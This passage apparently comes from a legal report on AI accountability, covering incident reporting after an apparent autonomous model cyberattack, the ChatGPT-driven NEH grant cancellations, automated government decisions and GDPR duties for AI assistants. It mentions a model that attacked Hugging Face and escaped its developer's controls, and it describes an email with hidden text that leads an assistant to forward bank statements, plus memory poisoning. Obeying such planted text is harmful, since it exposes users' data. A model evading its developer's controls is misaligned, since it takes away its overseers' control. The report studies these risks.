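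Even if SB 53 applied, OpenAI could have complied without revealing much. The law requires a report to give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, the day after it found evidence that it was responsible, probably gave at least as much detail. OpenAI also told law enforcement.

OpenAI also reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems and mentions harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. A cyberattack that damages no physical property may not meet that definition. The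 European Commission interprets the duty to report as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026 to the AI Office.

California may soon require more. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack if the governor had not vetoed it. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but the company has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An executive order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers losses of control like this one. LawAI proposes that developers report every autonomous cyberattack by a model and every case in which a model bypasses its developer's controls,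 even if no one is harmed. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report what its staff saw in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

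## A US agency cancels grants on ChatGPT's say

OpenAI's software was also central to a case in which OpenAI was not sued. In April 2025 two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. DOGE was a cost-cutting body that President Trump had set up within the Executive Office of the President. The officials had used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling many of the grants. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. She also rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT.

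ChatGPT sorted grants here rather than acting as an AI agent. It returned short answers, and people compiled the lists and sent the letters. But McMahon's reasoning depends on who had the power to cancel a grant and who chose the test for cancelling it. A court would have to ask the same questions if an AI agent had read the files and sent the letters itself, though it would have fewer witnesses.

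### One question for every grant

Under the process Congress set for the NEH, expert panels and staff assess each grant application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the chair decides. The agency almost never canceled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for roughly two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations.

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff went through the grants made under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from DOGE. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

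Fox also looked for reasons to cancel the grants that staff had rated not applicable. He submitted each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet to ChatGPT with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

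ChatGPT classified as DEI a project on the history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. Its explanation only restated the project's description and added the tag "#DEI". It also classified as DEI the Boston Symphony Orchestra's plan to digitise radio tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promoted inclusion.

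McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them. That is a guess, and the prompt largely explains the results without it, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to an undefined idea of inclusion. A better model might not have flagged the concert tapes, but the question would still have been very loose.

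Fox put the answers into lists for Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside the agency. Only about 40 of the Biden-era grants survived, including editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

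### Who had the power to cancel

Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grant holders sued, arguing that DOGE had acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. When no statute gives a right to sue, US courts hear this kind of claim only if no law rules out review, no other adequate procedure exists, and the officials plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them.

McMahon found that the plaintiffs met all these conditions. Congress had given the power over NEH grants to the chair, and had made any consequences after an award depend on the recipient failing to fulfil the grant's purposes. It had given DOGE no power over the grants. The president's orders could not give DOGE that power either, because an executive order can direct how officials use an existing power but cannot create a new one. While arguing to keep DOGE's records private, the government had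 also told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", and an adviser cannot cancel grants over the chair's objections.

The government answered that McDonald had made the decision, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon ruled without a trial, which a judge may do only if there is no genuine dispute about the important facts. She held that the emails contradicted McDonald's testimony too clearly for the testimony to create a genuine dispute. He also could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. The evidence is strong, but the government can challenge the lack of a trial on appeal, because judges are normally supposed to leave conflicts between a witness and the documents to a trial.

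If McDonald had read the lists and decided for himself, this ground would largely have disappeared. The ruling therefore gives agencies a reason to involve the official named in the statute before the software's results become final, but little guidance on how much attention that official must pay. McDonald read some of the explanations, objected to them and was overruled, so McMahon did not have to consider the case of an official who approves a list without reading it.

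### Free speech and equal treatment

The First Amendment lets the government choose its own message but bars it from punishing private people for theirs. McMahon held that NEH grants pay for private speech. Grant holders keep the copyright in their work, and their publications carry a notice that the views expressed are not necessarily the agency's. The government did not have to create the programme, but once it had, it could not cancel grants over ideas it disliked. McMahon treated DEI as a viewpoint and Fox's prompt as a filter for finding it.

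The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that kept a federal family-planning programme from promoting abortion. Congress had written the restriction on abortion into that programme's statute. The NEH's statute, by contrast, requires the agency to support work on minority cultures and to give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars and institutions.

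A grant holder could have a free speech claim even if the funded work, such as a history of plastics, expressed no obvious view on diversity. McMahon cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a police department had demoted an officer because it wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor. The Supreme Court held that he could sue because the department's motive mattered, even though it had its facts wrong. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's mistakes did not help the government, because a grant holder wrongly labelled as a supporter of DEI had lost money for the same forbidden reason as one labelled correctly.

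McMahon also found that the cancellations breached the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which limits the government's use of traits such as race and sex. She wrote that DOGE had "blatantly used" them, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for keywords. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* lists "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay" among them and notes that DOGE ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

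ChatGPT's answers followed the same pattern. It classified as DEI a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, and Fox defended that result under oath, saying that the film concerned "marginalized female voices". His testimony mattered because it showed that he shared ChatGPT's reason, whereas many officials who use an AI system will have no reason of their own to give.

### Blaming the chatbot

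The government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, had done any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. Private companies have also failed when they tried to disown what their chatbots did.

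An agency usually both chooses the question and adopts the answer, but it can do one without the other. A benefits office might buy a fraud detector whose developer selected the warning signs and keeps them secret. If the office stops payments because of a high score, McMahon's reasoning suggests that the decision is still the office's. A claimant who alleges deliberate discrimination would have more trouble proving it, because the office may not know that the score depends on, say, a person's country of birth. The Workday case raised the same difficulty for employers that do not know how a vendor's tool works.

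Closer human review would not have made the NEH cancellations lawful either. Someone who checked each of ChatGPT's answers might have kept the grants for the concert tapes and the history of plastics, but staff who apply a forbidden test break the law however careful they are.

### The claim the judge left undecided

The plaintiffs had also called the cancellations "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. This claim most directly challenged the use of ChatGPT, because the test is whether an agency's choice follows rationally from the relevant facts.

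McMahon did not decide the claim, because the other grounds led to the same relief. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that challenges under this Act to cancelled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims for money against the government. The Authors Guild and the individual grant holders conceded that these orders appeared to block their claim in McMahon's court, but reserved the right to raise it later.

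The cancellations would probably have failed the test. Fox's process left out the applications, used an undefined term and produced explanations that McDonald himself found irrational in places. The letters also did not mention DEI, and instead told grant holders that their projects no longer matched the agency's priorities and that they had materially broken the terms of the grant, although nobody had checked for breaches.

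But winning on this ground would have given the plaintiffs less, because an agency that loses for lack of a good explanation can usually try again with a better one. The free speech ruling forbids the criterion itself, so a more accurate model or a longer explanation would not make the same cancellations lawful.

Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that the judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. That is different from ordering it to pay. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant. If the NEH withheld the other $10,000 for a new reason, he might have to sue again in the Court of Federal Claims.

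As of November 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit was considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. The plaintiffs won that point, so the government is presumably challenging it. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal over offices and programmes that the NEH closed, with argument set for 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

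### From 27 documents to 3,700

A court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, the material the agency had when it decided. The Administrative Procedure Act calls for the "whole record", which covers everything the decision makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. None explained how the grants were chosen, and none mentioned keywords or ChatGPT.

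On 18 December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and let the plaintiffs seek further evidence. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, including spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers. McMahon later wrote that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched in good faith.

The order changed the result. Earlier in 2025, with less evidence, the judge had held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to succeed in arguing that DOGE lacked authority. With the full record, they won on that claim without a trial. If the 27 documents had been the whole record, the government could have defended the cancellations as an ordinary change of priorities, and the court might never have learned about the prompt.

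The order means that agencies using AI must include prompts and outputs in the record if they inform a decision. An agency cannot leave them out by calling them drafts or background research. But the whole-record rule comes from the same Act as the claim McMahon left undecided, so plaintiffs who bring only constitutional claims would have to obtain the prompts through ordinary discovery.

The government can also produce only the records that somebody kept. ChatGPT's answers survived because Fox copied them into a spreadsheet, one row per grant. An AI agent that opened each file and sent each letter without keeping a log would have left much less evidence. A useful record would include the prompt, the model version, the material the model received, its answer, and the name of whoever approved or changed the result.

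### A tax letter that decided nothing

The New York court treated a computer's output as the government's own act. Eight years earlier, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had let the tax office disown a letter its computer system produced.

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel all the interest. An officer named Celantano agreed to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay the tax itself, and thought the office would consider the interest later. Celantano entered some details into a template, and the system generated a letter and sent it from another location without him reading it first.

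The letter contained an offer to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that most of the interest was still outstanding. Measured against the November statement, the difference was

$1,156,787.72 − $839,115.43 = $317,672.29

After several requests, the office cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had no power to make this later decision because it had already decided in his favour.

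Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment settled the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no earlier decision, and Pintarich lost. The judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

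The third judge, Kerr, would have treated the letter as binding on the tax office. He reasoned that Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, was doing his normal job, and had sent a letter that anyone would take for a decision. If Celantano had dictated the letter and signed the typist's mistaken version without checking it, nobody would doubt that it was a decision. Kerr also pointed out that the bank had relied on the letter. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that he accepted the majority's test as a fair description of most decisions but doubted that it suited decisions made by software.

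Kerr's approach is better for people who deal with automated offices, since they cannot know what an official was thinking. It could be expensive if an office uses a faulty template to send the same generous letter to 10,000 taxpayers. But under Kerr's approach the office could still argue that a mistaken decision was legally invalid, an argument the tax office chose not to make against Pintarich. Kerr also has the stronger argument about how often such disputes will arise. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) describes an Australian government plan to link and automate its processes so that they need less human intervention.

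Pintarich might have done better with a claim in contract, or in estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The judges raised both possibilities at the hearing but ruled that it was too late to add them, because the tax office would have presented different evidence at trial if they had been raised there. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that a further appeal to Australia's High Court failed. Even a senior tax official called the outcome "a bad look", and a tax journal article used the phrase as its title, *‘It is a bad look’*.

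The American and Australian rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Fox and Cavanaugh had made a decision without the legal power to make it, while Celantano had the power but had not made up his mind. The Australian rule still creates a poor incentive, because the less attention officials pay to their letters, the more easily their office can avoid being bound by them.

The rule could also hurt people whose applications are rejected by software. Australia's main statute on judicial review covers "decisions", so these people might have no decision to challenge. They could argue that the refusal has no legal force because nobody decided on it, but that alone would not get them the benefit. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, calls for a flexible and modern reading of the word "decision" to avoid such results.

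### Making the computer's output official

Parliaments can solve part of this problem by statute. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the decision of a government agency. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 similarly lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which the law then treats as the minister's own. Lawyers say such a provision "deems" the output to be an official's decision.

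If a program refuses a visa under this kind of statute, the refusal counts as a decision for which the minister is answerable, and the applicant does not have to prove that any human considered the case. If the program malfunctioned, the Migration Act lets the minister replace the result, but only with one more favourable to the applicant. A comparable rule in tax law would protect taxpayers from officials who identify only the errors that benefited the taxpayer.

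It is less clear that a deeming statute would have helped Pintarich. The software did not assess his request for relief. It filled in a template after an officer chose to send a letter about something else, so the tax office could still have argued that the program had decided nothing. Much government software also does something short of making a whole decision. The Federal Court of Australia's *iDecide*, a speech about automation in migration law, includes systems that make only part of a decision, or merely recommend one, among automated systems.

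A deeming statute also does not ensure that a decision meets its legal requirements. Australia's tax commissioner may cancel interest in special circumstances if it would be "fair and reasonable". A statute could make a program's answer the commissioner's answer, but a court could still ask whether any person or program had considered Pintarich's circumstances. Nor would such a statute have made the NEH's cancellations valid, because these statutes cover programs that the responsible official has arranged to use, and McDonald did not know that Fox was using ChatGPT.

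### Home care by formula in Arkansas

People who lose a benefit need to know why so they can decide whether to object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients the reasons before it stops their payments. Arkansas faced this requirement when it used an algorithm to make decisions about home care.

The state provided this care to disabled people on low incomes through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours. Under the new system, a nurse still asked the questions, but an algorithm used some of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The algorithm cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

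Recipients challenged the change on two grounds. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal court found that the state's notices to individuals did not adequately explain why their hours had fallen. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), recipients argued that the state had adopted the system without properly telling the public. State law required it to publish proposed rules and invite comments, and its notice had not explained the switch to the algorithm. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order temporarily barring the state from using the algorithm.

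The litigation revealed that the algorithm was inaccurate, though neither ruling depended on its accuracy. The software had mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes, so some people had received too few hours. A recipient told only that the computer had reduced her hours could not have found such an error. She or her nurse might have seen it at once if the notice had listed her diagnosis and the answers that determined her group.

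A ruling about notice is weak because the state can publish a better notice and bring back the same formula. A federal court in Idaho went further in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), which concerned a formula for the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The judge examined the data behind the formula, found it too unreliable to satisfy due process, and required regular testing, which is much closer to an order about how to build and run the system.

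The NEH's grant holders were worse off than the people in Arkansas when their letters arrived. The grant holder writing a history of plastics could have explained in two sentences that the project had nothing to do with DEI, but nothing in the letter suggested that DEI was the objection. McMahon did not rule on whether the Constitution entitled grant holders to better notice.

### How closely should a court look?

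The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing administrative law can accommodate machine learning. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguish between letting the public see what the government does and giving the public reasons for it. They think an agency can give adequate reasons by stating what an algorithm is for and showing that it has designed and tested the algorithm to serve that purpose, without explaining every calculation inside the model.

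The NEH's process clearly fails this test. Fox never defined what he was looking for, and nobody compared ChatGPT's answers with the judgement of people who knew the projects, even though the spreadsheet already showed that staff had rated these same grants not applicable. A court could reach that conclusion without expertise in language models.

More careful agencies would be harder to judge. For example, an agency might have lawful authority to cancel grants for projects that have stopped work. It could define "stopped", test a model on 500 old files, and find that the model agrees with experienced staff 90% of the time. If the model then marked 300 current grants for cancellation, the agency could give a respectable account of its method. But if one in ten of those results were wrong, 30 people would lose grants they should have kept, even though the model performed well on average.

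Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court decides how much procedure is due by weighing the individual's interest, the risk of error and the value of an extra safeguard, and the cost to the government. Checking 300 files for 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, or $6,000 at $60 an hour. If each grant is worth $60,000, the 30 errors would cost grant holders $1.8 million, so a review that catches only a few of them is worth paying for. The same check would waste money if the model were sorting routine letters into folders.

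Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), puts more emphasis on what the person affected can find out. She recommends that automated systems keep audit trails, so that officials can explain each decision and people can contest it. That would have helped in Arkansas, where the problem was a hidden error, but it would not have been enough in the NEH case, where even a perfect audit trail would only have recorded 1,400 unlawful cancellations. Still, the trail would have reached the court much sooner, and perhaps officials would write different prompts if they expected a judge to read them.

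Courts can review most of this without understanding a model's internal workings. They can read the question an official asked the model, consider whether the material supplied was enough to answer it, and check what happened to the answers people disagreed with. These are familiar tasks for judges. Review becomes harder when an AI agent chooses its own questions and gathers its own material, because the reasons for a result may be spread over hundreds of steps.

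### OpenAI was not in court

McMahon's order does not bind OpenAI, which did not have to pay or change anything. Under the federal rules of procedure, an injunction covers the parties, their officers, employees and legal agents, and anyone who knowingly joins them in defying it. A company that sells general-purpose software to the public is not in any of these groups just because an official used its product.

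A separate lawsuit against OpenAI would be unlikely to succeed. The grant holders had no contract with the company, and their losses were purely financial, so the economic loss rule would probably block a negligence claim. They would also struggle to show that ChatGPT was defective. It gave a vague answer to a vague question, and the agency, not OpenAI, decided to cancel a scholar's funding based on 120 characters of text.

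In Arkansas and Idaho, the formula was built for the task, so an order to stop using it or to test it affects the product more directly. Even then, the duty falls on the state, which must pay to fix the system or persuade its supplier to fix it under their contract. If the contract does not require the supplier to correct errors or explain the formula, the state may have to pay for the repair as well as the lawsuit.

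A ruling like McMahon's is therefore most likely to affect developers through procurement. An agency that must give a court its prompts and outputs has good reason to buy software that records them, along with the model version that produced each answer. But Fox needed only ChatGPT and a spreadsheet, which shows how easily officials can bypass such software.

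## Credit scores, personal assistants and call-answering software under privacy law

The scholars who lost their humanities grants had little hope of suing OpenAI, because officials had decided to cancel the grants. European data protection law, however, sometimes applies to the company that produced the answer someone else acted on. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision, even though a lender refused the loan.

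### When a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a private company that sells predictions of whether people will repay their debts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the claimant had asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and the court that heard her appeal asked the CJEU whether Article 22 of the GDPR covered the score.

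Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met.

- There is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software used personal data to predict a person's behaviour, which the GDPR calls profiling, and nobody disputed that this condition was met.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

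The hard question was whether a credit score is itself a decision. The CJEU held that it was, relying on the German court's finding that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score therefore counts as a decision largely because of how other companies use it.

The CJEU's better argument was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. People have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, but SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

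SCHUFA may therefore calculate such scores only under one of Article 22's exceptions (contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent). The ban applies even if nobody complains. A German statute on credit scoring might have provided legal authorisation, but the German court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR, because it regulated how businesses use scores rather than how agencies produce them.

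The CJEU gave no percentage for how often a lender must follow a credit score before the score itself counts as a decision. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain line, the score is a decision. If it looks at their payslips and refuses 55 of them, the decision is probably the bank's own. A credit agency may not know how each customer uses its scores. Like Workday, it has a reason to ask customers to declare that they decide for themselves, though what they do in practice should again matter more than the wording.

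The ruling also has a limit that matters for AI developers, because Article 22's duties fall on controllers, not on the processors that handle data for them. SCHUFA was a controller because it kept its own records on people and chose its own method.

Suppose a letting agency in Madrid licenses an AI agent that reads applications and rejects applicants it finds unsuitable. If the agent's developer scores applicants from its own database of past tenants, its position is much like SCHUFA's. If the software only reads files the agency provides and follows the agency's instructions, the developer is probably a processor, and the agency alone must comply with Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling applies more easily to companies that hold data about people than to companies that only build the software.

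### What the company has to explain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's press release. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet owed her "meaningful information about the logic involved", but she got nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

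The customer, CK, went back to court. An expert appointed by the judge thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The judge asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required the company to disclose.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The company cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its system is complicated.

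The company also can't refuse access just by calling the method a trade secret. It must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not settle the question in advance.

AI agents make this duty harder to meet. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on AI agents. A lettings company's agent assesses a possible tenant using incorrect information. If the agent had drawn on many data sets and made its own inferences from them, the company might be unable to find the original error. Under the Austrian ruling, a company in the EU could not use the number of sources its agent consulted as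 an excuse for not listing them, so it would need a log of what the agent read.

A company that uses a formula can easily explain how other data would have changed the result, by changing one number and calculating again. An AI agent based on a language model may give different answers to the same application, so the company would have to repeat the test. It might find that the agent accepts the tenant in 15 of 100 runs with a monthly income of €2,400, and in 90 of 100 with €2,900. The tenant would learn more from these results than from the model's own explanation, which is no more reliable than the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked.

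### Who is responsible for a personal assistant?

A personal assistant is harder to classify than a credit agency or letting agency, which is a business whose decisions are fairly easy to identify. Suppose Elena, who lives in Dublin, subscribes to an assistant that reads her email, drafts replies and sends them. The app maker runs the service on its own servers and pays another company for the use of a language model. Elena's inbox contains messages in which her friend Maya, who has never heard of the app, discusses her own cancer treatment.

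Elena may look like a controller because she decides what the assistant should do, but the GDPR does not apply to people's purely personal or household activities, and its introduction gives correspondence as an example. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU refused to apply the same exemption in an earlier law to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page. Elena could likewise lose the exemption if her assistant published Maya's news on a website. She would also lose it if she used the assistant for work. For example, if she were a self-employed accountant whose assistant answered her clients, she would be the controller of their data.

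The exemption protects Elena but not the companies that supply the assistant. The app maker could argue that it is only a processor because it follows Elena's instructions. That argument is weak for an ordinary consumer app, because the app maker usually decides which parts of the inbox the assistant reads, how long to keep that data, and which other companies receive it. A company that makes those decisions is a controller.

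The model's developer is normally a processor, except when it trains on the emails for its own purposes. Companies can be joint controllers when they decide together why and how to process personal data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held that a clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook later did with the data. By the same reasoning, an app maker that lets the model's developer collect emails for training could share responsibility for handing them over.

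| Arrangement | User | App maker | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private user, data used only for the user's tasks | Exempt | Probably controller | Processor |
| Private user, developer also trains on the emails | Exempt | Probably controller, perhaps jointly for passing on the emails | Controller for the training |
| Self-employed accountant answering clients | Controller | Usually processor | Usually processor |
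| Private user, everything runs on the user's own computer | Exempt | No role if it receives no data | No role if it receives no data |

In the last arrangement, nobody owes Maya duties under the GDPR, but fewer companies see her emails. The Australian whose AI agent removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist had a similar setup, except that Maya's model also runs at home. The ICO expects most people to get their assistants from companies instead of building their own.

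The ICO says one new risk of AI agents is that it can be difficult to decide who is a controller and who is a processor. It does not accept that an AI agent could be responsible in place of a company. Developers and deployers may not fully control an agent's behaviour, but they still choose whether to release it and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO also doubts that members of the public could set up and maintain the necessary safeguards. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* infers that the burden may fall on suppliers, but notes that the ICO's report is expressly not guidance.

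### How much of the inbox may it read?

Under purpose limitation, a controller must specify why it is collecting personal data and may not use the data for an incompatible purpose. The maker of an assistant that can do almost anything is tempted to choose a purpose such as "helping the user", which would cover almost any use of Maya's emails. The ICO warns against purposes this broad and recommends a specific purpose for each stage of developing and using an AI agent. A purpose such as "finding messages needed for a task the user has requested" would at least rule out building a profile of Maya.

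Under data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data its purpose requires. To book a table for Elena's birthday, the assistant needs her calendar for one evening and perhaps the guests' messages about what they eat. It does not need to read the rest of her inbox. The ICO says organisations should not give an AI agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

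Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an AI agent could see, and to give it more access once it had proved reliable. Others preferred to give it wider access from the start, because more context helps it do better work. For example, Elena might ask the assistant to forward a hospital letter to Maya's brother David. If it can see only Elena's address book, which contains two Davids, it may pick the wrong one, while an old email from Maya might show which one is her brother. But the assistant could also ask Elena which David she means, without reading anything else.

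Maya's emails raise a further problem because they contain health data, which the GDPR forbids using unless a specific exception applies. Elena's consent to the app's terms does not count as Maya's consent, and no other exception clearly fits the app maker. The ICO tells organisations to assess whether their AI agents could use or infer sensitive data, and to find a valid legal ground or restrict the agent technically. A filter that keeps medical messages away from the assistant would reduce the problem, but the filter would still have to examine the messages.

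Controllers and processors also have a separate duty to take security measures appropriate to the risk. An attacker could send Elena an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward her bank statements, and a language model may treat that text as an instruction. The ICO also mentions attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. An assistant with access to Elena's email, calendar and accounts puts all of them at risk at once. It would be safer if ordinary code stopped the assistant from sending anything to a new address until she approved.

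Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. A controller must build protective measures into its product, which by default may use only the data it needs for each purpose. An assistant that connects to Elena's whole inbox unless she finds and changes a setting would be hard to defend. The ICO's examples of poor design include systems connected to databases they do not need and systems that nobody can monitor or stop.

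### A hospital letter reaches the wrong David

Suppose the assistant sends Maya's hospital letter to the other David, who is her manager. Article 82 of the GDPR lets Maya claim compensation from the app maker if it broke the regulation and this caused her damage. Distress counts as damage, so the economic loss rule does not block her claim. A liability cap in Elena's contract would not bind Maya.

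A single mistake does not prove an infringement. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), employees of an electronics shop gave one customer's purchase and documents, including details of his income, to another customer, and recovered them within about half an hour. The CJEU held that the mix-up alone did not show that the shop's security measures were inadequate, but that the shop had to prove they were appropriate. For the app maker, a record showing that the assistant checks ambiguous names with the user would be good evidence. If the assistant had guessed between the two Davids, the company would have little evidence that its measures were appropriate.

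In *juris* (2024), a company had sent a lawyer advertising after he objected, and argued that its staff had not followed instructions. The CJEU held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority. The ruling concerned people, but the app maker would have an even weaker case if it blamed its software assistant for disobeying instructions.

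Maya would still have to prove her damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person on a networking site. A German court awarded the applicant €1,000, but an appeal court overturned the award. The CJEU held that feelings such as fear or annoyance can be damage if the claimant proves that they had those feelings and that the infringement caused them. Maya should find this easier to prove than someone whose letter came back unopened, because her manager now knows about her illness.

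If several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage, Maya can claim the full amount from any of them. But a processor is liable only if it broke one of its own duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The model's developer may have done neither, even if its model picked the wrong David. If the assistant had displayed the manager's name and employer and Elena had pressed "send", the app maker could argue that it was not responsible at all. Elena would be exempt from the GDPR, so Maya would have to rely on other Irish law for any claim against her.

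### The UK has already changed the rule

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions. The new provisions took effect in February 2026. A company may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as a legitimate interest. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

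The Act defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A company must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, challenge the result and get a human to intervene. A lettings company in Leeds could therefore let an AI agent reject applicants without their consent, if they could get a person to review the decision. This is quicker for the company, but applicants who don't know their rights or have already found another flat will rarely ask for a review.

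The CJEU's rulings since the end of 2020 do not bind UK courts, though judges may consider them. A British credit agency could therefore argue that its score is only preparation for a lender's decision. The government can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. According to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, the ICO planned to consult during 2026 on new guidance about automated decisions under the Act.

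### The EU is still negotiating

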